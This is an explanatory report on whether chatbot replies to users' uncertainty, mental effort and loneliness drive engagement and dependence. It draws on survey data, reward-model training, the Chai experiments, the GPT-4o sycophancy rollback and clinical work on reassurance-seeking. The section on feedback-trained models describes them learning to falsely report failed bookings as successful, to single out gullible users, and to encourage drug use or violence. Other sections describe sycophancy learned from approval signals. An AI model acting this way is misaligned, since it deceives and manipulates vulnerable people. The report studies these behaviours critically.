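# How chatbots respond to users' uncertainty, mental effort and loneliness, and whether this makes users dependent

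## What the three triggers are, and what engagement and dependence mean

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Some are assistants that answer questions and help with nearly any kind of task, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Others, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer the user a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to. As more people bring personal matters to these programs, psychologists, computer scientists and lawmakers have begun to ask whether the replies keep users talking longer than they otherwise would, and whether some users become unable to manage without chatbots.

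A trigger is an inner state that prompts someone to open a chatbot or keep using it. The three triggers in this report are uncertainty, mental effort and loneliness. A man who notices that a mole has changed shape is uncertain what it means, so he describes it to ChatGPT and asks whether to worry. A student who has done all the reading for an essay faces mental effort when she struggles to write a coherent next paragraph, so she pastes in her notes and asks for a draft. A woman awake at one in the morning is lonely and has nobody she would want to wake, so she starts telling a chatbot about her day.

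The three people are invented, but their behaviour is ordinary. In February 2026, 20% of US adults said they had used chatbots for medical advice and 38% of employed adults had used them for tasks at work, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The sleepless woman resembles the people interviewed for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, who use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. When asked what time of day they turned to a chatbot, they repeatedly answered, "When I'm alone." Some meant late at night or during insomnia, and others meant the time after a work meeting or before a date. Not all of them were lonely, and some found time alone with the chatbot a rest from other people.

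### Two theories that connect these states to chatbots

The better-known account comes from Nir Eyal, who writes about consumer psychology for people who build products. His *Why messaging apps are so addictive* describes a four-step cycle he calls the Hook Model. It begins with a trigger, which can be external, such as a notification, or internal, such as an emotion or a routine. The second step is an action, the simplest thing a person can do in the hope of relief, such as tapping an icon. The third is a variable reward, which gives the person what they came for but leaves them wanting a little more. Eyal draws on B. F. Skinner's experiments on intermittent reinforcement, in which an action became more frequent when its reward came unpredictably. In the last step, investment, the user adds contacts, preferences or content, which makes the product more valuable to them on the next visit.

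Eyal argues that after enough rounds, people no longer need a notification to open the product, because the feeling alone prompts them to: "when we're lonely, we check Facebook." By the same reasoning, people could come to turn automatically to a search engine, or now a chatbot, when they are unsure.

Parts of the cycle fit chatbots fairly well. The student's trigger is a paragraph she does not want to face, her action is a paste and a click, and her saved chats and settings are an investment. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 28% of Americans who use chatbots for personal or social purposes had customised the bot with instructions on how to treat them, and 19% had given it a name. The variable reward fits less well. A man asking about a mole wants a dependable answer, and a chatbot whose answers varied unpredictably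 would serve him worse. Messaging apps also send notifications when other people reply, whereas a chatbot has no such source of notifications unless the company builds one.

The Hook Model is Eyal's design manual for businesses, not a tested theory. In a live chat reported in *How the 'Hook Model' Can Turn Customers Into Addicts* (Entis, 2017), he told readers, "Every product that needs a habit needs a Hook." His examples are products that succeeded, so they don't show how many others had all four steps and failed. Skinner's work supports one step but provides little evidence for the cycle as a whole. In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely. This is compatible with the idea of an internal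 trigger, but it doesn't show that the design of the apps created the habit. Eyal thinks talk of technology addiction is "way overblown" because he believes people are easy to persuade and hard to coerce.

The other account comes from academic psychology and concerns anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits, motives or feelings to things that are not human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three factors govern how strongly people do this:

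- Knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply to the thing in question.
- The person wants to understand and predict what the thing will do (psychologists call this effectance motivation).
- The person lacks company and wants it (sociality motivation).

A chatbot scores high on the first factor for almost everyone because it produces fluent sentences. Loneliness matches the third factor directly. Uncertainty matches the second, effectance, only loosely, because effectance concerns the need to make sense of the object itself, and the man with the mole is puzzled by his skin, not by ChatGPT. None of the three factors is a wish to avoid mental effort, so Eyal's "simplest behaviour" comes closer to explaining the student.

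Epley, Waytz, Cacioppo and Akalis reported in 2008 that lonelier people attributed more human qualities to gadgets, and that experimentally inducing loneliness had a similar effect. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* found the same correlation in 178 people, and also found that thinking about a close, supportive relationship weakened the tendency to humanise things. A review for robotics researchers, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, treats results of this kind as support for the theory.

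*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of 885 Americans, found weak or no support for the link across gadgets, pets and supernatural beings. It was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. People humanised gadgets more when the gadgets seemed harder to control, which is consistent with the effectance factor. The editor's summary, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Chambers, 2024), called the result a non-replication and noted that later studies of the 2008 claim had already produced mixed results. One reviewer was concerned that anthropomorphism scores were low overall. If hardly anyone sees a gadget as a person, there is little variation for loneliness to explain. The team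 tested only the correlation and did not try to induce loneliness.

The theory may fit chatbots better than gadgets. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which lonelier people humanised chatbots more, trusted them more and felt more emotionally connected to them. These findings are also correlations. The loneliness factor is a reasonable hypothesis about chatbots but somewhat doubtful as a general law about objects.

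### Engagement, dependence, liking and wanting

Engagement means how much a person uses a chatbot, measured in messages sent, minutes spent or days on which they come back. A company can get these counts from its logs, but they don't measure whether the use did any good. The logs would look the same whether the man with the mole sent thirty messages because he was getting a careful account of what a dermatologist would check, or because each answer calmed him for four minutes.

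Dependence is continued use that a person finds hard to reduce, or that leaves them less able or willing to manage without the chatbot. It takes two main forms here.

Emotional dependence means relying on the chatbot for comfort or company, and its sign is distress when access ends. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked its companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters; 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. These answers are predictions, which are weaker evidence than how people behave when a service shuts down. Missing a chatbot is also much less serious than being unable to cope without it.

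Cognitive reliance means handing thinking or decisions to the chatbot, as when a student uses a chatbot's draft unchanged or someone acts on its advice without weighing it. People rely on calculators and maps too, mostly without harm. Reliance becomes dependence when the person's own ability or persistence falls. The student, for example, now writes worse paragraphs unaided than she did before, or gives up on them sooner. To show this, a researcher needs a measurement from before the reliance began or a comparison group that never had the chatbot.

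Research on motivation makes a further distinction, between liking and wanting. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) defines liking as the pleasure an experience gives and wanting as the drive to seek or continue it. Rating a conversation as enjoyable straight afterwards is a sign of liking, while coming back unprompted, or stating an intention to, is a sign of wanting. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can go on seeking something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in a month-long trial of chatbots that varied in how hard they tried to build a bond.

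In rare, severe cases, the separation between wanting and enjoyment accompanies drug abuse or gambling. More often the harm is milder, and the activity crowds out sleep, exercise or time with other people. Whether heavy chatbot use counts as a behavioural addiction is disputed. Falling enjoyment alone does not prove there is a problem, since novelty also wears off in good friendships while attachment deepens. It is more worrying when users keep wanting to return but do not benefit. Engagement figures cannot detect this, because a return visit counts the same whether or not the user still enjoys the conversation.

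### Three senses of "exploiting" a trigger

The complaint that chatbots exploit loneliness or doubt can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

**Design by a company** means that someone at the firm decided the product should respond to a user's state in a way that lengthens use. Internal documents or staff testimony could show this, as could records of a product test in which managers kept one version because lonely users stayed longer with it. A commercial motive alone is not enough to show design. Eyal said in 2017 that he saw companies almost daily whose business required frequent unprompted use but who had never planned the four steps of their hook.

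**Learning by a model in training.** Developers train chatbots with a reward signal, a score that training pushes upward. If the score tracks users' approval of short exchanges, flattering or affectionate replies may score well even if nobody asked for them. Kirk and colleagues warn that models "may learn to exploit human susceptibility to social connection" in this way. Company memos would be weak evidence of this, since people at the company may not have noticed it. It is more useful to compare the same model before and after a stage of training, or two copies trained with and without the approval score. To count as exploiting a trigger rather than general friendliness, the behaviour should also be stronger or more effective when the user is unsure, tired of a task or lonely.

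**Dependence can be an unintended effect of being helpful.** For example, a man gets a sound answer about his mole and comes back with his next worry, though nothing in the reply was meant to bring him back. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning people to an ordinary chatbot or to an equally accurate one without engagement hooks, meaning wording that extends a conversation or invites a return beyond what the user asked for. If both groups return equally often, or lose the same amount of skill, the hooks are not the cause. "Exploit" would then be a poor word, though any loss of skill would be just as real.

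The categories can overlap. If a company discovers that its model has learned to prolong goodbyes, sees that usage is up and leaves the behaviour in place, the learned behaviour has become a designed one. Users' impressions cannot show which category applies. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 27% of companion users said their bot at times wants to keep them talking, which is compatible with all three explanations. Intent and dependence also need separate evidence, since neither proves the other.

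### Companion apps, general-purpose assistants and their users

A companion app is sold as a friend or partner, and its customers want a bot with a name, a personality and apparent feelings. A general-purpose assistant is sold as a tool, and company is one of its many uses. The difference matters when judging the makers' intent, because Replika advertises its warmth, while ChatGPT's warmth might be a by-product of training.

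Assistants have far more users than companion apps. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of US adults said they ever use ChatGPT, while 3% (7% of those under 30) said the same of Character.ai. Assistants are also more widely used among people who turn to AI for personal reasons. Of the companion users in the Elon University survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.ai. Kirk and colleagues found a similar split in Britain, where 68% had used general-purpose systems and 5% had used a system made for companionship, apparently among people who had turned to AI for company or support. A study confined to companion apps would therefore miss most of the people who talk to a chatbot for company.

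How many such people there are depends heavily on the question.

| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, May 2026 | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal or social uses in the past six months | 27% |
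| Kirk and colleagues, 2025 | 2,028 UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Gallup, reported by Gault, November 2026 | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The 27% is higher than Pew's 4% because it covers seven uses, including amusing or entertaining oneself. Only 20% of that group had used a chatbot for companionship when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. The British figure likewise falls from 33% to 8% for weekly use and 4% for daily use. The single-digit figures are the better guide to regular use by adults.

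Counting conversations instead of people gives yet another picture. According to Tom's Guide's *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship*, Anthropic analysed 4.5 million conversations with Claude and found no large-scale turn to chatbots for relationships, therapy or friendship. Someone who asks for help with code forty times a month and for comfort once would count as a user for emotional support in Pew's survey, but only one of their forty-one conversations would count as emotional support in Anthropic's data.

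Young people are much more likely than average to use chatbots for emotional support or companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. For companionship, the figures are 7% and 1%. Among Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had tried an AI companion at least once and 33% had used one for social interaction or relationships, according to Common Sense Media figures in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. This means more than half of the teenagers who had tried one had not used it for social interaction or relationships.

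The Gallup study found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but it could not establish whether loneliness led to the use, the use affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Among adults, the link with isolation is less clear. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that those most likely to use AI for emotional support were aged 25 to 44, better off, married and religious. Socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor. These findings do not rule out loneliness as a reason, because married people can be lonely and wealthier people may simply get new technology earlier.

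## How training on user approval and usage can produce engagement-seeking

In the last stages of a chatbot's training, developers score its answers and adjust it to produce more like those that score well. What the score measures strongly affects whether the chatbot learns engagement hooks or sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests).

### From human ratings to a reward

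Developers start with a language model that predicts text, then train it to imitate examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

People cannot rate every response by hand, so developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. In the standard method, paid raters compare two replies, A and B, to the same prompt x. Developers adjust the reward model R until its scores predict the raters' choices:

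P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[R(x, A) − R(x, B)])

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The chatbot itself, written π, assigns a probability to every possible reply y. Training adjusts those probabilities to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average covers many prompts and the replies the chatbot writes to them. KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from π₀, the model before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty discourages strange text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Truth and the user's welfare affect the result only through their effect on R, and R can measure quite different things.

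| Reward | What the company records | What kind of reply gains |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's preference | Which of two replies a paid rater prefers | One that looks accurate and helpful to an outsider |
| Thumbs-up | Which button the user presses | One that pleases the user at that moment |
| Conversation length | Whether the user sends more messages | One that leaves the user something to answer |
| Return visit | Whether the user comes back on a later day | One that gives the user a reason to come back |

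Suppose the chatbot gives the man with the changed mole a clear list of warning signs and advises him to see a dermatologist that week. A paid rater may well prefer this answer to vague reassurance, but the man himself might give a thumbs-up to the reassurance because he was hoping to hear it. If he reads the good answer and closes the app, that answer gets a low score under a reward for longer conversations. A reward for return visits could favour either answer, since he may come back because the advice proved sound or because the reassurance wore off.

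### Zo and Chai

Companies were trying to make chatbots engaging before they trained them on user approval and usage. Microsoft's Zo, which played a quirky 21-year-old woman, talked with more than a million people on Facebook Messenger and other platforms between late 2016 and early 2019. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) explains that Zo mostly retrieved its replies from a collection of more than 80 million pairs of statements and responses, which engineers had gathered from public forums. A machine-learning model ranked the pairs that best matched what the user had typed. Editors pruned the collection to give Zo stable tastes in food and music, and the team released a new game or similar activity every week.

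The Zo team counted exchanges per session and sessions per week. Analysts also read the full logs of 2,000 users and grouped the users by their reasons for chatting, partly to learn how to increase engagement with each group. The team therefore explicitly wanted to lengthen use, though editors and engineers did much of the work, with no reward signal to automate it.

Chai Research automated it. The company runs an app on which chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters, and Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, set out to build chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention." Their main measure was mean conversation length:

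MCL = total user messages in all sessions ÷ number of sessions

Three sessions of 4, 10 and 22 messages give a mean conversation length (MCL) of 12 messages. The team also measured retention, the share of users who chat again a given number of days after their first conversation. They considered retention the measure companies often want most, but 30-day retention takes 30 days to measure, while conversation length is available within hours.

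Their method had four steps:

1. They trained GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data had produced bland replies.
2. They labelled replies in the app's logs automatically. In the simplest scheme, a reply got a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages afterwards and a 0 otherwise.
3. They trained a reward model to predict, from the recent conversation, how likely a new reply was to earn a 1.
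4. For each user message, the chatbot generated several candidate replies (four by default), and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

The last step, best-of-N sampling, doesn't change the chatbot's parameters, but it still shifts the replies users see towards a higher reward. Irvine and colleagues treated it as a first step towards full reinforcement learning. With K set to 1, the last reply in every conversation gets a 0, whatever it contains. This makes some sense in an entertainment app, where people may leave because they are bored, but in an assistant it would give a 0 to an answer that ended the conversation by settling the user's question.

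When trained on 12 million labelled replies, the reward model made the chatbot's conversations about 51% longer than without it, and the best version made them about 70% longer. A separate 30-day experiment assigned new users to chatbots whose reward models predicted different things.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
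| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes: a 30% rise would mean that 13 users in a hundred returned instead of 10. The reward that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Asking for a different reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, so avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have brought more of them back than lengthening each chat did. Training on star ratings achieved little by comparison, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on length, perhaps because 84% of ratings already had four stars.

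The Chai experiments are strong evidence that a reward based on users' behaviour can increase use, because they compared large groups of real users. Irvine and colleagues did not analyse what the winning replies had in common, so livelier storytelling or emotional pressure could explain the increase. Chai plainly meant to increase engagement, but the team did not measure users' loneliness, wellbeing or difficulty stopping use.

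### Learning to single out manipulable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines the content of replies that such training favours. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the chatbot and gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

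Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. When a tool for booking flights failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. It learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. When simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

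At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Few real people seeking therapy would reward bad advice, so the researchers then made most simulated users in that setting respond better to sound advice. Background notes described the gameable minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

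A small calculation explains why. Take 1,000 users, of whom 20 are gameable. Suppose careful advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while encouragement earns one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. (These percentages are invented.)

| Strategy | Thumbs-up from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-up from 20 gameable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful advice for everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
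| Encouragement for everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Careful advice for ordinary users, encouragement for gameable ones | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The chatbot gets the most approval by treating the groups differently. A company that tracked only average approval would see it rise from 78.8% to 80.2% and might take this for a modest improvement. If the gameable group were smaller, the gain would shrink but stay positive as long as the chatbot could tell the groups apart.

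Targeting raises approval only if the chatbot can reliably tell gameable users from ordinary ones. In this example, wrongly encouraging an ordinary user loses as much approval as encouraging a gameable user adds, so 20 mistakes among the 980 ordinary users would cancel the gain. The simulated users came with clear descriptions of their character. Targeting also emerged when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, but real people give less clear clues. A chatbot with a memory of past conversations may have many such clues, though. It usually has no information about paid raters, so this kind of targeting is much harder when they provide the ratings.

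Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to replace outright lies with subtler discouragement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for the user.

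The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some would reward harmful replies, so the results don't show how common such users are. The researchers also call the setting with undecided users unrealistic, because a harmful choice there led to a good experience that raised later ratings. The models were small by current standards, and commercial developers combine user feedback with many other signals. Williams and colleagues point to work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. This makes it more believable that training on feedback could teach models to mislead people outside a simulation, but not that models would target particular users.

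The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. They show a model learning to win approval, but they cannot show whether users would talk longer, return more often or become dependent. The researchers made some users overdependent from the start, so the chatbot did not cause that trait.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI gave millions of users an updated version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on thumbs-up data. Soon after the rollout finished on 25 April, people complained of absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. OpenAI said the updated model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

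OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, OpenAI said the update had introduced a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the primary signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check."

The weights matter because the total reward is a mixture. Suppose the older signals score an honest reply at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while thumbs data score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs data carry 20% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.68 to 0.58. At 50%, flattery wins by 0.70 to 0.65. A signal that is useful in small amounts can therefore reverse the outcome once it counts for more. (OpenAI has not published the real weights, and these numbers only illustrate the principle.)

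It is less certain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer information, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The model's hidden instructions may have been a simpler contributing cause. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them, including an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone. Pliny said that after the rollback, the model was instructed to avoid ungrounded flattery. Comparing two copies of the model, identical except for the thumbs signal, would show how much that signal contributed, but neither of OpenAI's explanations reports such a test.

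OpenAI also considered usage data when choosing which version to release. It tests promising versions on a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, preferences between paired replies and usage patterns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the fullest account of that choice. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

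OpenAI confirms the main point, that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off but positive signals from users outweighed their concerns. Choosing between finished models in this way resembles Chai's choice between candidate replies, on a larger scale. A company that releases the version with the most returning users will favour whatever model habits bring people back, even if it keeps a promise not to train on engagement.

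The episode looks like learned behaviour that managers failed to stop. It is poor evidence of a plan to exploit lonely or uncertain users, since OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy and the company withdrew the update within days. But OpenAI replaced it with GG, a version from March that was among the recent updates Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The company therefore knowingly accepted some sycophancy, though the reported reason was to preserve those improvements rather than to increase usage.

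### Usage as a company goal after the rollback

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about how much time people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came for, and that less time was often a sign of success. It also tracked daily, weekly and monthly return visits, which it took as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful. But people can also return out of a habit they would like to break.

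The same month, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Heath recounts in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that many users missed the older model and that the company quickly brought it back. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This is good evidence that usage mattered to senior managers, but it does not establish that anyone changed the model's replies to meet the target.

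In June 2026 several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety. The company told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively" and already had protections in place. The New York attorney general's demand for information covered advertising, sycophancy and the ways OpenAI keeps people using the service, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In October eight other states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. These are allegations, but the cases may make internal records public.

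### What the business model rewards

A company's interest in long chats depends on how it charges. Ignoring fixed costs, its monthly profit from one user is roughly:

profit = fee + messages × (advertising income per message − cost per message)

A subscriber who sees no advertisements pays the same fee however much they write, but each message adds to the provider's computing bill. By this reasoning, a provider that charges a flat fee loses money by dragging out conversations. Computing power is also scarce. Stellar Moments, a site that summarises podcasts, reports from an interview with Turley that OpenAI cannot train models on chips that are serving ChatGPT.

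The argument is sound about length, but the company also needs users to renew their subscriptions. Suppose the fee is $20 a month, close to what ChatGPT users commonly pay, and each message costs the company one cent, a figure chosen for illustration. An extra hundred messages then costs $1. If the habit they create raises the chance of another month's payment by more than five percentage points, the extra messages roughly pay for themselves. A flat fee therefore gives the company a reason to avoid needless messages, but also a reason to encourage attachment. The same trade-off applies to free users who might later subscribe, except that no fee covers the cost of their messages in the meantime.

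Another reply is that annoying habits drive customers away. The Chai results give this some support, because avoiding replies that users rejected did more for retention than prolonging conversations. People can also return to a product because it is useful, without any feature designed to draw them back. Turley has said that people who stop using ChatGPT often return months later when they find new uses for it, according to StationLM's *BG2Pod with Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview. But flattery doesn't always annoy people, so a market that punishes tiresome chatbots can still reward overly agreeable ones. The people who tried HH before its release liked it, and the loudest complaints about GPT-5 came from users who found it cold.

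Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Engagement-Optimized Care* that commercial incentives favour engagement over the wellbeing of people who use chatbots for emotional support. They followed 18 such users in the United States, some of whom described dependency and kept using chatbots despite their worries, often because therapy cost too much or friends seemed tired of listening. The interviews are useful evidence about why people keep using chatbots, but they cannot establish what the companies optimised for, since some of these people might also have kept using a well-meant, helpful chatbot.

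Advertising weakens the flat-fee argument most. By June 2026 OpenAI had launched advertising in ChatGPT and filed to sell shares to the public. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicted that the filing would increase the pressure to make money from ChatGPT. If a message costs one cent to answer and brings in two cents from advertisers, each further message adds to profit, so a long conversation with a free user is profitable even if that user never subscribes.

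## Uncertainty: reassurance, advice and agreement

The man with the changed mole asks ChatGPT whether to worry, reads that many such changes are harmless, and feels better. Two hours later he wonders whether he described the edge of the mole properly, so he asks again. Each reply relieves his doubt, and the relief makes him more likely to ask when the next doubt comes. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, meaning that a behaviour becomes more frequent because it ends something unpleasant.

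### The clinical account of reassurance

Clinicians see this loop in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people repeat actions to quiet intrusive thoughts, and in health anxiety, a persistent fear of illness. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* treats excessive reassurance-seeking as a safety behaviour, something a person does to reduce a perceived threat. It works much like repeatedly checking a lock, except that asking can also pass some responsibility for the feared harm to whoever answers.

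Reassurance brings only temporary relief, according to *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, and in the long run it helps to maintain the symptoms. For example, a woman who fears she has caught a disease from a door handle asks her husband, hears that she is fine, and calms down. She never learns that she would have been fine without asking. In the usual psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, she therefore touches the handle and then neither washes nor asks. She has to stay uncertain long enough to notice that what she feared does not happen.

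Seeking reassurance online could become a loop before chatbots existed. In cyberchondria, a person keeps searching online about health even though it makes them more distressed. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a pooled correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety, which is strong but does not show which comes first. One person interviewed for *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* had seen a video about a patient who ate a lot of the interviewee's favourite food and developed fatty liver disease. The interviewee had since spent hours every day researching diet and health.

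Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that a chatbot could strengthen the loop of doubt and reassurance. They say the effect of any source of reassurance depends on how fast it answers, how completely it removes the doubt, how closely it addresses the particular fear, how hard it is to ask, and how often it will answer before refusing. A husband hesitates, gets tired and may eventually agree with a therapist to stop answering. A chatbot replies within seconds at any hour, and the user can regenerate the reply until it fits the fear exactly. It may also accept the premise of an irrational question and list remote possibilities in a soothing tone, which confirms that the fear deserved an answer.

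The idea that reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn in exposure treatment is clinical theory, and Zaboski and colleagues write that no study has yet tested it. They think a person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would interfere in the same way.

### What has been observed in chatbot users

The most detailed clinical description is *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026), which reports on one patient, "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She had finished university without AI and began using ChatGPT in 2024, when her boss recommended it for emails to customers. Over the next two years she increasingly turned to it when she felt uncertain. She used it several times a day while she was applying to graduate schools or going through a breakup, and could go days without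 it in calmer periods.

Her questions follow the clinical pattern closely. She would ask whether an email read as aggressive, change it, and ask "How about now?" She uploaded conversations with a new partner and asked whether he was losing interest. She knew that chatbots flatter, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked whether it was "just saying that". Asking it to predict her graduate school results distressed her more, but she found it hard to stop, which looks like wanting without liking. She eventually told her therapist that she feared she was becoming dependent. When the therapist asked whether she had lost competence or confidence, she decided it was mostly confidence.

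Hailey meets this report's definition of dependence because she found it hard to reduce her use and felt less able to write without help. But she had sought reassurance from other people long before she used ChatGPT, and Armstrong relied on clinical observation and Hailey's own account, without standard measurements. This makes it unclear whether ChatGPT caused her loss of confidence. Her case does show that the loop can develop with a general-purpose assistant, and over emails and text messages as well as illness.

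Larger studies add limited evidence. Much of the interest is in intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to find uncertain situations distressing even when a bad outcome is unlikely. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* proposes this tendency as one link between certain personality traits, such as narcissism, and problematic use of AI. In *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest, as a reason for their study rather than a finding, that it may predispose people with OCD to harmful AI use. The 24 adults with OCD they interviewed in 2024 mostly doubted that AI was accurate enough for psychiatric care, and several valued the reassurance of a human clinician.

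*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* found that students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher on a chatbot dependence scale, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for social and academic background. General anxiety is broader than difficulty with uncertainty, so this result doesn't refute the clinical account, but it does make it less likely that anxious people as a group are heavily dependent on chatbots.

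### Advice about personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots about doubts that no examination could settle, such as whether they treated a friend badly. A chatbot can relieve this kind of doubt by taking the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of such replies, with 2,405 people in the United States.

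In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged each poster to be at fault, but participants did not know this. Each participant read one reply, which either approved of the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum's judgment. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written it.

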